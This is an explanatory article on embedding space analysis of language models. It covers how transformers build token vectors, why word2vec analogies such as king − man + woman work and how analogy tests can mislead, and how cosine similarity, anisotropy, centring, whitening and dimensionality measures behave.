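# Embedding space analysis of large language models

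## Vectors inside a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Internally, the model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The list gives the position of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Embedding space analysis studies how far apart these points lie, in which directions they differ and what shapes they form together. Researchers use it to find out how a model represents words, facts and social categories, and some use it to look for social bias and try to reduce it.

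A vector's meaning depends on where in the model it comes from. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, and all transformers produce their vectors in the same sequence of steps.

### From text to prediction

Before a language model processes text such as "Thanks for all the", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units of the model's input and output. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokenizer tends to split rarer words into several tokens. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which matches brain recordings to a model's vectors, gives the example of "corkscrew", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1 divides into "c", "orks" and "crew".

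The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, uses 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224 for the four words above. The numbers only mark each token's place in the vocabulary and have no meaning. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) points out that token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20.

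The address leads to one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token embedding, the fixed vector that the model looks up before it takes any context into account. Training sets the numbers in the table along with the rest of the model's weights, or adjustable numbers. The table has one row for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use widely, has 50,257 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 2B has 256,000 (Liu and Han, 2026, *ICA Lens*). Each row has 512 numbers in the original transformer and 4,096 in Meta's LLaMA-7B.

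A model also needs information about word order, since "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words. GPT-2 has a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the embedding at that position. Most newer models instead encode position inside the attention layers, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

From here on each token has its own running vector, which starts out as the token embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave it the name residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in the largest GPT-3, and each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. Neither layer replaces the running vector. Each one computes an output and adds it on:

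vector after the block = vector before the block + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, then, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. (A rescaling step comes before each layer. It changes the copy that goes into the layer and leaves the stream itself as it was.)

Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one token's vector to another's. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones, called a query, a key and a value. To update the vector of the last token, "the", the layer compares its query with the key of each token up to and including "the" itself. It does this with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so that (2, 1) · (3, 4) = 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. The layer divides these scores by a constant, and a function called softmax turns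 them into positive weights that sum to 1. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer adds up the value vectors in those proportions, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of "the". Several units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. In models that generate text from left to right, later tokens get a weight of zero, so they can't affect the vectors of earlier ones.

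The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feedforward layer, processes each token's vector separately. One matrix expands the vector, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer. A simple function then sets the negative numbers to zero, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original length. Newer models replace the simple function with more elaborate ones. Many researchers think of these layers as a store of learned associations, in which a pattern in the incoming vector causes the layer to add whatever usually goes with that pattern.

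After the last block, the vector for "the" reaches the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector with a token's column is that token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a well-trained model, "fish" should get a high probability.

Many models use the transposed embedding matrix as the unembedding, but this last step does not undo the first. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer without any blocks, in which the token embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best predict what usually follows the current token. Given "Barack", it should favour "Obama", whereas a true inverse would return "Barack". The same shift happens gradually in a full-sized model. Jurafsky and Martin write that the residual stream mostly represents the current token in the early blocks and usually represents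 the next token in the highest ones. For a related reason, *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* takes its context-dependent vectors from layer 20 of Llama's 32 and avoids the last layer.

### One embedding, many activations

A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it processes text. Unlike a token embedding, an activation depends on the surrounding text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with the sentences "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". Both uses of "bank" start from the same row of the embedding table, but they have very different vectors by the end of processing.

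Suppose a simplified model uses vectors of two numbers, the first standing for money and the second for water, and its row for "bank" is (1, 1). In the river sentence, attention gives weight to "river" and adds (0, 1), which makes the activation (1, 2). In the other sentence, "deposited" and "money" add (1, 0), which makes it (2, 1). In real models, the individual numbers have no such labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Much of the analysis therefore deals with directions and angles, which can involve all the numbers at once.

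Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small, using a short paragraph they wrote about a woman named Maya. The word appears four times, twice meaning a financial institution and twice meaning the edge of a river. At each layer, they split its vector into component directions, which they had labelled by hand after looking at the texts that activate them. The four uses necessarily had the same vector in the embedding table, and its strongest component was labelled "Bank, Mortgage". The vectors diverged in later layers. By layer 10, the bank Maya visits for cash at the start of the story had strong components for departments and investment, while the grassy bank she sits on had components for crouching, body movement and open areas.

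In the fourth use, a human reader knows that "a bank of earth" is a riverside. But the model works from left to right, so when it processes "bank" it has already seen the mention of counters, accounts and vaults, but not "of earth". As expected, the activation still contained the components for departments and investment at layer 10. The first use is harder to interpret. Liu and Han take its financial components as a sign that the words "Maya stopped at the" already support a financial reading. However, the fixed embedding may simply favour the financial meaning, since the grassy bank also still had a financial component at layer 8.

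"Embedding space" can mean the space of the lookup table or the space of the activations at some layer. The table holds one vector per token and is fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input text. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that people often call the residual stream vectors "the embedding", but they preferred the term "residual stream", partly because the stream can hold information about tokens other than the current one. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the two kinds of vector "static" and "contextualised" embeddings. It clusters the static ones and finds that they already contain a range of semantic information. The table is therefore worth studying, but findings about it don't automatically apply to the layers above.

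The term "activation" is too vague without a location. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded vectors at six points in every block, or 192 points across the 32 blocks of LLaMA-7B. In the middle blocks, attention outputs and MLP outputs lay in clearly separate regions. Layer numbering also varies. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), layer 0 is the lookup table, which the study leaves out because its vectors don't contain any context yet. Liu and Han's layer 0 is the output of the first block, which already reflects context. Many words consist of several tokens, and studies represent these words differently. *From Associations to Activations* averages the tokens' vectors, while *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* keeps only the last token's vector.

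### The basic measurements

A handful of operations recur in almost every method, and the toy "bank" vectors are enough to show them.

Vector arithmetic means adding or subtracting vectors number by number. The difference between the money bank and the river bank is (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1), an arrow that points from the river sense to the financial one. In a famous example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". With one number for royalty and one for gender, the sum would be (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1), a royal woman. Mikolov and colleagues found such regularities in 2013 in the vectors of earlier language models, in the same period that produced the program word2vec. Real embeddings are messier than this sum suggests. When Liu and Han decomposed the token embeddings of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B, "king" and "queen" shared a "Royal" component, but each also had a strong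 component for its first letter.

The length of a vector, also called its norm, is the square root of its dot product with itself. For (3, 4) that is √(9 + 16) = 5.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two activations of "bank" have a dot product of 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and a length of √5 each, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. In the lookup table, both occurrences of "bank" had the same vector, so their cosine similarity was 1. Because length has no effect, (1, 2) and (2, 4) also have a cosine similarity of 1, though the second is twice as long.

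A projection is the part of a vector that lies along a given direction. Its signed length is the dot product of the vector with that direction scaled to length 1. Scaled this way, the arrow (1, −1) becomes roughly (0.71, −0.71). Along it, the money bank scores 0.71, the river bank −0.71 and the original embedding (1, 1) scores 0. The sign of the score distinguishes the two senses, and its size measures how far the vector lies toward one of them. In practice, as Svozil notes, the score depends on which baseline the researcher chooses as zero, and on the layer and data that supplied the direction.

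Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without labels. It subtracts the average from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which their projections vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to it, and so on. For example, the vectors (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) have an average of zero. Their variance is 4.5 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), so a single number per vector, its projection onto the first component, preserves 90 percent of the variation. PCA is therefore commonly used to draw plots. It can also describe a whole space. Elhage and colleagues applied it to the token embeddings and unembeddings of large models and found most of the variation in a fairly small share of the dimensions.

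In this example, PCA ranks the direction (1, −1) last, even though it is the one that separated money from water. Large variation also doesn't necessarily indicate anything interesting, because it can come from a few very long vectors. Ning and colleagues found such vectors at the first position of a text, where activations in the middle layers were far longer than anywhere else. They left these out of most of their plots to make the other structure visible.

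### Access

A researcher needs the model's weights to study the lookup table. Studying activations requires running the model on text and recording its internal vectors, and changing an activation requires intervening while the model runs. Anyone with enough computing power can do all of this with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Liu and Han used public software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, to collect a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

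Closed models, which include the leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, do not give outsiders access to their internal vectors. Outsiders can only send text and get text back. Some companies also sell vectors for whole passages, for use in search, but these are the final output of an embedding service and do not show what happens in the layers of the company's chatbot. As a result, much of the published evidence concerns models far smaller than those most people use. The developer of a leading closed model is best placed to check whether it contains a pattern found in a model with two billion weights.

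### Present, used, useful

Even with full access to a model, researchers still have to interpret its activations. Showing that a pattern is present is the easiest part. If a simple classifier can tell from the activations whether a text is about a man or a woman, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a later layer may cancel a strong signal before it reaches the output. A classifier can also pick up information that no later layer uses.

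Testing whether a model uses a pattern requires an experiment that intervenes in its computation. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, in which a model names Seattle as the city of the Space Needle. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" fell sharply. They then restored the original activations one at a time and recorded how much of the probability returned. Restoring activations in early MLP layers at the name, and in later attention layers at the end of the sentence, recovered the answer. This is evidence that the model uses those activations to recall the fact, at least for this kind of fact in this model.

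Practical decisions require still more evidence. Suppose a company ranks job applications with a language model, and an analyst finds a direction in the model's activations that separates women's applications from men's. Suppose shifting the activations along this direction also changes the ranking. Whether the company should remove the direction depends on whether removal makes the ranking fairer for real applicants, including those whose applications differ from the ones the analyst tested, and on what else it damages. Even after removal, the model may still use other details that can reveal an applicant's sex, such as the name of a college or a gap in employment.

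## How patterns of word use become geometry

An embedding table starts as random numbers. By the end of training, related words usually have similar vectors, although nobody supplies their meanings. The similarity comes from how people use the words. A reader who has never seen "koruna" can guess from "the ticket cost 200 koruna" and "she changed her euros into koruna" that it is a currency, because "dinar" and "peso" occur in the same kinds of sentence. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, a principle linguists call the distributional hypothesis and usually trace to a 1954 paper by Zellig Harris.

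Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, is the clearest case of patterns of word use becoming geometry. It has no attention mechanism or stack of transformer blocks, and it gives a word the same vector in every context. It is long out of date as language technology, but it is simple enough that researchers can derive by hand much of what it learns.

### Predicting the neighbours

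In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced two ways of training word vectors. CBOW predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, while skip-gram uses a word to predict the words around it. With the same training text and vector length, skip-gram correctly answered 55 percent of the questions in a set of analogies about things like capitals and currencies, compared with 24 percent for CBOW.

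Take the sentence "the old king wore a golden crown", and let the program look four words to either side. When it reaches "king", its training pairs include king–old, king–wore and king–crown. Every word has two vectors, an input vector for when it is the word in the middle and an output vector for when it is a neighbour. The score of king–crown is the dot product of the input vector of "king" and the output vector of "crown", and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

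P(crown | king) = exp(king · crown′) / sum over all words w of exp(king · w′)

The prime marks output vectors. Training adjusts all the vectors to make the neighbours that actually occur more probable.

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which could contain millions of words, and the program would have to recompute it for every pair. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced the sum with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real pair, the program draws a few random words (two to five are enough for a large body of text) and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. The function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a dot product x into the probability that a pair is real. If "king" and "crown" have a dot product of 0, that probability is 0.5, which is too low for a real pair, so training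 moves the two vectors a small step towards each other. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 1. If the program draws "carburettor" as a random word for "king", training pushes those two vectors apart.

"King" and "queen" both occur near "crown", "throne" and "palace". Training therefore pulls their vectors towards the same output vectors, and they end up close together even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

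The word "the" occurs next to almost everything, so it provides little information about its neighbours. The program therefore randomly skips most occurrences of very common words. With the usual setting, it discards nearly 99 percent of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5 percent of the text.

### A compressed table of word counts

Whether two words attract each other depends on how often they would meet by chance. Let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of words i and j, and let P_ij be the probability of finding them together as a pair within the window. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from chance:

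PMI = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

Suppose that "king" makes up one word in 1,000 and "crown" one in 5,000. If words were paired at random, one pair in five million would be king–crown. If the actual rate is one in 625,000, the pair is eight times as common as chance predicts, and its PMI is 3, the base-2 logarithm of 8. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they do so less often.

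Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec would reach its training optimum if the dot product for every pair of words equalled the pair's PMI, apart from an adjustment for settings such as the number of random words. In effect, word2vec was compressing a table of word counts, though it looked like a small neural network. GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published the same year, explicitly counts how often words occur together, then fits vectors whose dot products, plus a correction for each word, match the logarithms of the counts.

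The equality with PMI holds only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table, and in practice they never are. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a table with 100 million cells, while a typical word2vec model might have 200 numbers per word. The vectors can therefore only approximate the table, and until recently it was unclear which approximation word2vec finds.

The approximation with the smallest total squared error produces much worse word vectors than word2vec. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) tested it on two billion words of Wikipedia. Its vectors solved 8.4 percent of a standard set of analogies, whereas word2vec's solved 68.0 percent. When two words rarely occur together, P_ij is close to zero and its logarithm is a very large negative number. The approximation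 wastes most of its capacity on fitting these extreme values.

Karkada and colleagues instead simplified word2vec's training objective slightly and solved the simplified version exactly. They found that it approximates a different table:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

M* is the difference between the actual and the chance frequency, divided by the average of the two. For pairs whose frequency is close to chance, M* and PMI are nearly equal. A pair that is 1.5 times as common as chance has an M* of 0.40 and a PMI of 0.41 (using natural logarithms here and below). For king–crown, at eight times chance, the values are 1.56 and 2.08. For a pair that never occurs, M* is −2 and PMI is minus infinity. Because M* always lies between −2 and 2, no single cell can dominate the fit. The best squared-error approximation of the M* table solved 66.3 percent of the analogies, almost as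 many as word2vec.

The approximation consists of the table's leading eigenmodes. An eigenmode is a pattern that assigns one number to every word, together with a strength called its eigenvalue. Multiplying two words' numbers by each other and by the strength gives the pattern's contribution to their cell, and the contributions of all the patterns add up to the table. For example, a table for "ship", "harbour", "judge" and "trial" might have a 1 wherever two words share a topic and a −1 wherever they don't. The single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), with a strength of 1, reproduces all sixteen cells, so one number per word is enough to store this table. Ship–harbour is 1 × 1 = 1, and ship–judge is 1 × −1 = −1. Tables of real text contain thousands of patterns, and a model with 200 dimensions keeps the 200 strongest. A word's vector consists of its numbers in those patterns, each scaled by the square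 root of the pattern's strength.

On Wikipedia, the strongest pattern picked out personal names, which are common in biographies. The second picked out words about government, and the third picked out words about geography. The hundredth was a jumble that included "doctor", "bar", "Oregon" and "ultimate". When training starts from very small random vectors, the simplified program learns the patterns one after another, strongest first.

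This result describes the simplified program, which uses one vector per word instead of word2vec's two and gives less weight to common pairs. But the simplified program scored 65.1 percent on the analogies, and its leading patterns closely matched those of word2vec, so the explanation very probably applies to word2vec too.

### Why king − man + woman gives queen

The earlier example of "king" and "queen" simply assumed that one number stood for royalty and another for gender. Word counts can supply such numbers. Suppose that the only two context words are "crown" and "he", and that the base-2 PMI values are as follows:

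| Word | with "crown" | with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| king | 3 | 2 |
| queen | 3 | 0 |
| man | 0 | 2 |
| woman | 0 | 0 |

If "king" is eight times as common near "crown" as chance predicts, and four times as common near "he", the base-2 logarithms of those ratios give it the row (3, 2). With (0, 2) for "man" and (0, 0) for "woman", king − man + woman is (3, 2) − (0, 2) + (0, 0) = (3, 0), which is the row for "queen". Subtracting "man" removes the association with "he" and leaves the association with "crown" unchanged.

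Each context word in this table is associated with only one attribute. The logarithm matters when a context word is associated with both. Suppose that royal words are eight times as likely as other words to occur near "prince", and male words four times as likely. If the two effects are independent, they multiply, so the ratios are 32 for "king", 8 for "queen", 4 for "man" and 1 for "woman". With these ratios, king − man + woman is 32 − 4 + 1 = 29, but the ratio for "queen" is 8. With base-2 logarithms, it is 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, which is the logarithm of the ratio for "queen".

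*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this idea. It describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, feminine or plural, and assumes that each attribute affects a word's surroundings independently of the others. The ratio P_ij / (P_i P_j) is then a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest case, the factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they don't, where s measures how strongly the attribute influences word use. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Switching one attribute therefore adds the same vector to every word, whatever its other attributes, and "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" become the corners of a parallelogram.

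With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, but their PMI table has at most nine eigenmodes, so short vectors can reproduce it without error. The parallelograms are exact no matter how strong or uneven the attributes are. Vectors built from the raw ratios form near-parallelograms only when the effects are weak and similar in size. If the factors in the "prince" example were 1.1 and 1.05 instead of 8 and 4, the raw sum would be 1.155 − 1.05 + 1 = 1.105, close to 1.1.

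Korchinski and colleagues found that, with Wikipedia's word counts, logarithms gave better analogies than raw ratios, as the theory predicts. This is compatible with the result of only 8.4 percent that Karkada and colleagues got from PMI, because Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, which kept extreme negative values out of their table.

The theory also explains a surprising experimental result. In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos deleted every sentence in which the two words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" occurred together, and the analogies still worked. In the model with eight attributes, removing all pairs that differ only in gender empties just 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. The relation between "king" and "queen" comes from how each occurs with the rest of the vocabulary, and the remaining cells still contain that information.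 An older theory, by Arora and colleagues, assumed that meanings spread evenly in all directions, which would make the eigenvalues of the PMI table roughly equal. In real text, the eigenvalues differ greatly.

Simply adding two vectors can also give sensible results, for a related reason. The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so a context scores highly only if it suits both words. Mikolov and colleagues found that the four nearest neighbours of "Russian" + "river" included "Volga River", but also "Moscow".

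Real vocabularies are more complicated than lists of independent yes-or-no attributes. The single vector for "bank" combines the contexts of several meanings. Some attributes form hierarchies, and others are not binary. Time of year, for example, arranges the names of the months in a circle.

### How researchers scored analogies

Mikolov and colleagues' 2013 test set contains 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals, currencies and family members, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. For each question, the program adds and subtracts word vectors and looks for the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only an exact match counts. A skip-gram model with 1,000 numbers per word, trained on six billion words of news, got 65.6 percent right, while random guessing from a vocabulary of a million words would have scored practically zero. A smaller model's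 errors were often near misses. It gave "larger" as the comparative of "small", "plutonium" as the chemical symbol for uranium, and "tapas" as the food that matches France as sushi matches Japan.

Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that they excluded the words in the question from the search. For a question built from "king", "man" and "woman", the program cannot return any of those three words.

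Results on these analogy tests depend heavily on excluding the input words from the possible answers. Without that rule, the word nearest to king − man + woman is "king". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed the rule and found that the nearest word was one of the two added words, here "king" or "woman", in 98 percent of cases. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) removed it for a widely used set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and accuracy fell from 74 to 21 percent.

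*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) shows that the cause is the direction of the arrows. The arrow from "man" to "woman" is typically about as long as the one from "king" to "queen", so it is long enough to reach "queen" from "king". But if it points more than 60 degrees away from "queen", following it from "king" covers less than half the distance toward "queen" and ends closer to "king" (assuming that the word vectors have equal lengths). Sixty degrees corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5. In the word2vec vectors measured in the paper, arrows for the same relation did tend to point the same way, but their cosine similarities were small.

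The rule makes the celebrated examples look better than they are, and some notorious ones look worse. Critics of word embeddings often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence of sexism. With the pronouns "he" and "she", the Google News vectors do return "nurse", but only because the rule forbids "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule, the answer was "doctor". The same happened with the better-known pairing of computer programmers and homemakers. Nissim and colleagues argue that a test can't show bias if it rules out the unbiased answer. They don't dispute that word embeddings contain social bias, for which other methods provide better evidence.

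Less visible choices also affect the results. One popular formula, applied to man, doctor and woman, returned "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist" depending on how many rare words the researcher had removed from the vocabulary. Researchers can also pick a striking word from further down the list of results. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed a question about race and still found an answer that seemed to confirm the bias they expected.

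### What the scores measure

Even with the question words excluded, the correct answer can be found without a consistent arrow. If "bananas" is the closest word to "banana", almost any small movement away from "banana" will find it. Linzen tested this by ignoring the example pair and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word, which solved 70 percent of the plural questions. Moving in the opposite direction to the arrow still solved 45 percent.

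Linzen also reversed the questions, which should make no difference if the same arrow connects every pair. Accuracy on US cities and their states fell from 69 to 17 percent, which is understandable because a state has many cities and no single arrow can lead from Illinois to the right one. But accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90 to 53 percent, even though each country has only one answer.

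A score can be high even as the geometry gets worse. When Karkada and colleagues added dimensions to their vectors, the computed answer moved farther from the true word, but it also moved farther from the other words, so the true word often remained the nearest.

Fournier and colleagues devised a better test of whether the arrows reflect real relations, which compares the arrows between true pairs with those between shuffled pairs. The shuffled pairs are needed because countries and capitals occupy different regions of the space, so an arrow from France to Beijing will point in roughly the same direction as one from China to Paris, even though both pairs are wrong. If the space encodes "capital of" and not just "country" and "city", the arrows between true pairs should be more nearly parallel than those between shuffled ones. Across forty relations with up to fifty word pairs each, several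 popular sets of embeddings passed this test overall. The regularities are real, though much weaker than the famous equation suggests.

Accuracy also varies by category. In Linzen's results, it ranged from 13 to 90 percent, and neither grammatical relations nor those based on knowledge of the world were consistently easier. Accuracy was low for currencies and adverbs but high for capitals and comparatives. Synonyms and antonyms are among the hardest relations, according to *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019). The attribute theory may explain why: "hot" and "cold" differ in temperature while "rich" and "poor" differ in wealth, so the pairs share no attribute that a common arrow could represent. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that the method also becomes less accurate as the two words of a pair become less similar.

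### From word counts to current models

Current language models need much more than pairwise counts to predict the next token, but the counts still matter because models seem to learn them first. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones. A model can learn early that "bank" goes with "money". Learning that "bank" means something else in "a bank of earth beside the river" depends on more words at once. If the later learning builds on the earlier, traces of the pairwise statistics should remain in the trained model.

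There is direct evidence that word statistics shape the geometry of embeddings. Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics how the vectors for months, years and US states should be arranged relative to one another. Their predictions matched word2vec-style embeddings, for which the mathematics holds, and the activations of a large language model, for which nobody has proved it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis of word2vec to a simplified model of next-token training, where concepts also emerge as principal components of the training text's statistics.

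These results support using word2vec to model how the geometry begins, especially in the fixed embedding table. They explain less about activations. "May", for instance, can be a month or a verb. When a prompt makes clear it is a month, the vectors for the twelve months form a more regular circle as they pass through the layers. Pairwise counts are the same for every prompt, so they can't account for that change.

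## Distance and similarity between internal vectors

A simple way to find out what a vector represents is to look at the vectors nearest to it. An analyst picks a token, computes its cosine similarity with every other token in the vocabulary and examines the highest-scoring tokens. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists such neighbours for the embedding table of GPT-2 Medium, where "Nissan" lies close to "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota", and "56" to "57" and "58".

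Tokens can be neighbours in embedding space without meaning the same thing. "East" is near "West", presumably because they occur in the same contexts. Other neighbours are related only by spelling. For example, "Z" is near "zag" and "zipper", and the fragment "acial" is near "acebook" and "ournal", which are "Facebook" and "journal" without their first letters.

A cosine value is also hard to interpret on its own. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the embedding tables of eight recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and found that the average cosine between two tokens was 0.016 to 0.030. Values near zero are normal in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because the positive and negative products in a dot product mostly cancel. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.016 above or below zero. The average cosine between a token and its closest neighbour was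 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. A cosine of 0.4 therefore indicates a close relation in these tables, but the activations of two unrelated words can easily have a higher cosine.

### The narrow cone

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three early models with context-dependent vectors. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last, which means the vectors all lay within a narrow cone. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy.

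Anisotropy can reverse the interpretation of a cosine similarity. If the activations of "bank" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but two random words in the same layer average 0.99, the uses of "bank" differ from one another more than unrelated words do, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context changes them very little. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from each result. After this correction, the vectors of a single word in different sentences were less alike in higher layers. Words like "the" and "of" varied most, although they don't have many meanings.

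Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few coordinates produced most of the high average cosine similarity associated with the cone. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution to the average. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97 percent of it. In two layers of XLNet, another transformer, a single coordinate contributed 99 percent or more. The largest contributor in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

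A coordinate that is large but constant across tokens raises all the cosines without changing their ranking much. The large coordinates here also varied from token to token, so they largely determined which tokens looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5 percent of the variation in the old ones. When they did the same with word2vec, the new cosines explained 99.8 percent.

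They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Those coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Repeating Ethayarajh's analyses without these coordinates gave very different results, so the 2019 findings about context are less secure than the finding that raw cosines are high.

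### Centring and whitening

The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a dot product of 9 and a length of √10 each, so their cosine similarity is 0.9. All of this similarity comes from the first coordinate. If the average vector in the layer is (3, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.

Subtracting the average vector is called centring, and the average should come from a large and varied sample. The average of just the two vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) is (3, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it would leave (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions and so have a cosine of −1.

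Centring removes the component that all the vectors share. Analysts usually want this when comparing words, but the model may still use the shared component. In the last layer, for example, the shared component can raise the scores of some tokens regardless of the input text.

Standardisation centres the vectors and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which prevents a few large coordinates from dominating the cosine. After Timkey and van Schijndel applied it, cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and most of the apparent decline in how well later layers represent word meaning disappeared.

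Whitening centres the vectors, finds their principal components and divides the projection onto each component by the standard deviation along that component, so that every direction has a variance of 1. In the PCA example from the first section, the variance was 4.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). Whitening turns (2, 1), the money bank, into (1, 1) in the new coordinates, and (1, 2), the river bank, into (1, −1), so their cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.

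Whitening discards the difference between strong and weak directions. This helps in the "bank" example, where the weak direction separates the two meanings. But in real activations, a weak direction may contain mostly noise, which whitening enlarges until it counts as much as everything else. Whitening also requires more vectors than dimensions, since a direction without any variation can't be rescaled. It is equivalent to using a different inner product, and the choice of inner product also affects concept directions.

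### How many dimensions the vectors use

A model may have 4,096 numbers per vector and still place most of the variation in a few directions. Effective rank expresses this as a single number. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along each principal component, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With ten equal shares, the effective rank is 10. In the "bank" example the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the effective rank is about 1.4, although the vectors have two dimensions.

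Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying within the set. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) calls this the "effective degrees of freedom". Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle specifies each point, but an effective rank of 2, because they vary equally in two directions. Many estimators use the distances between near neighbours. When the radius around a point doubles, the number of neighbours within it roughly doubles on a curve and quadruples on a surface.

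Different estimators of intrinsic dimension can give different numbers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary texts with shuffled copies, then repeated the comparison with three other estimators and found consistent behaviour. Lee and colleagues use a definition based on PCA, counting the principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 Medium, the count was 508 for "56", 577 for "police" and 635 for the fragment "oit". Tokens with lower counts tended to have neighbours with related meanings.

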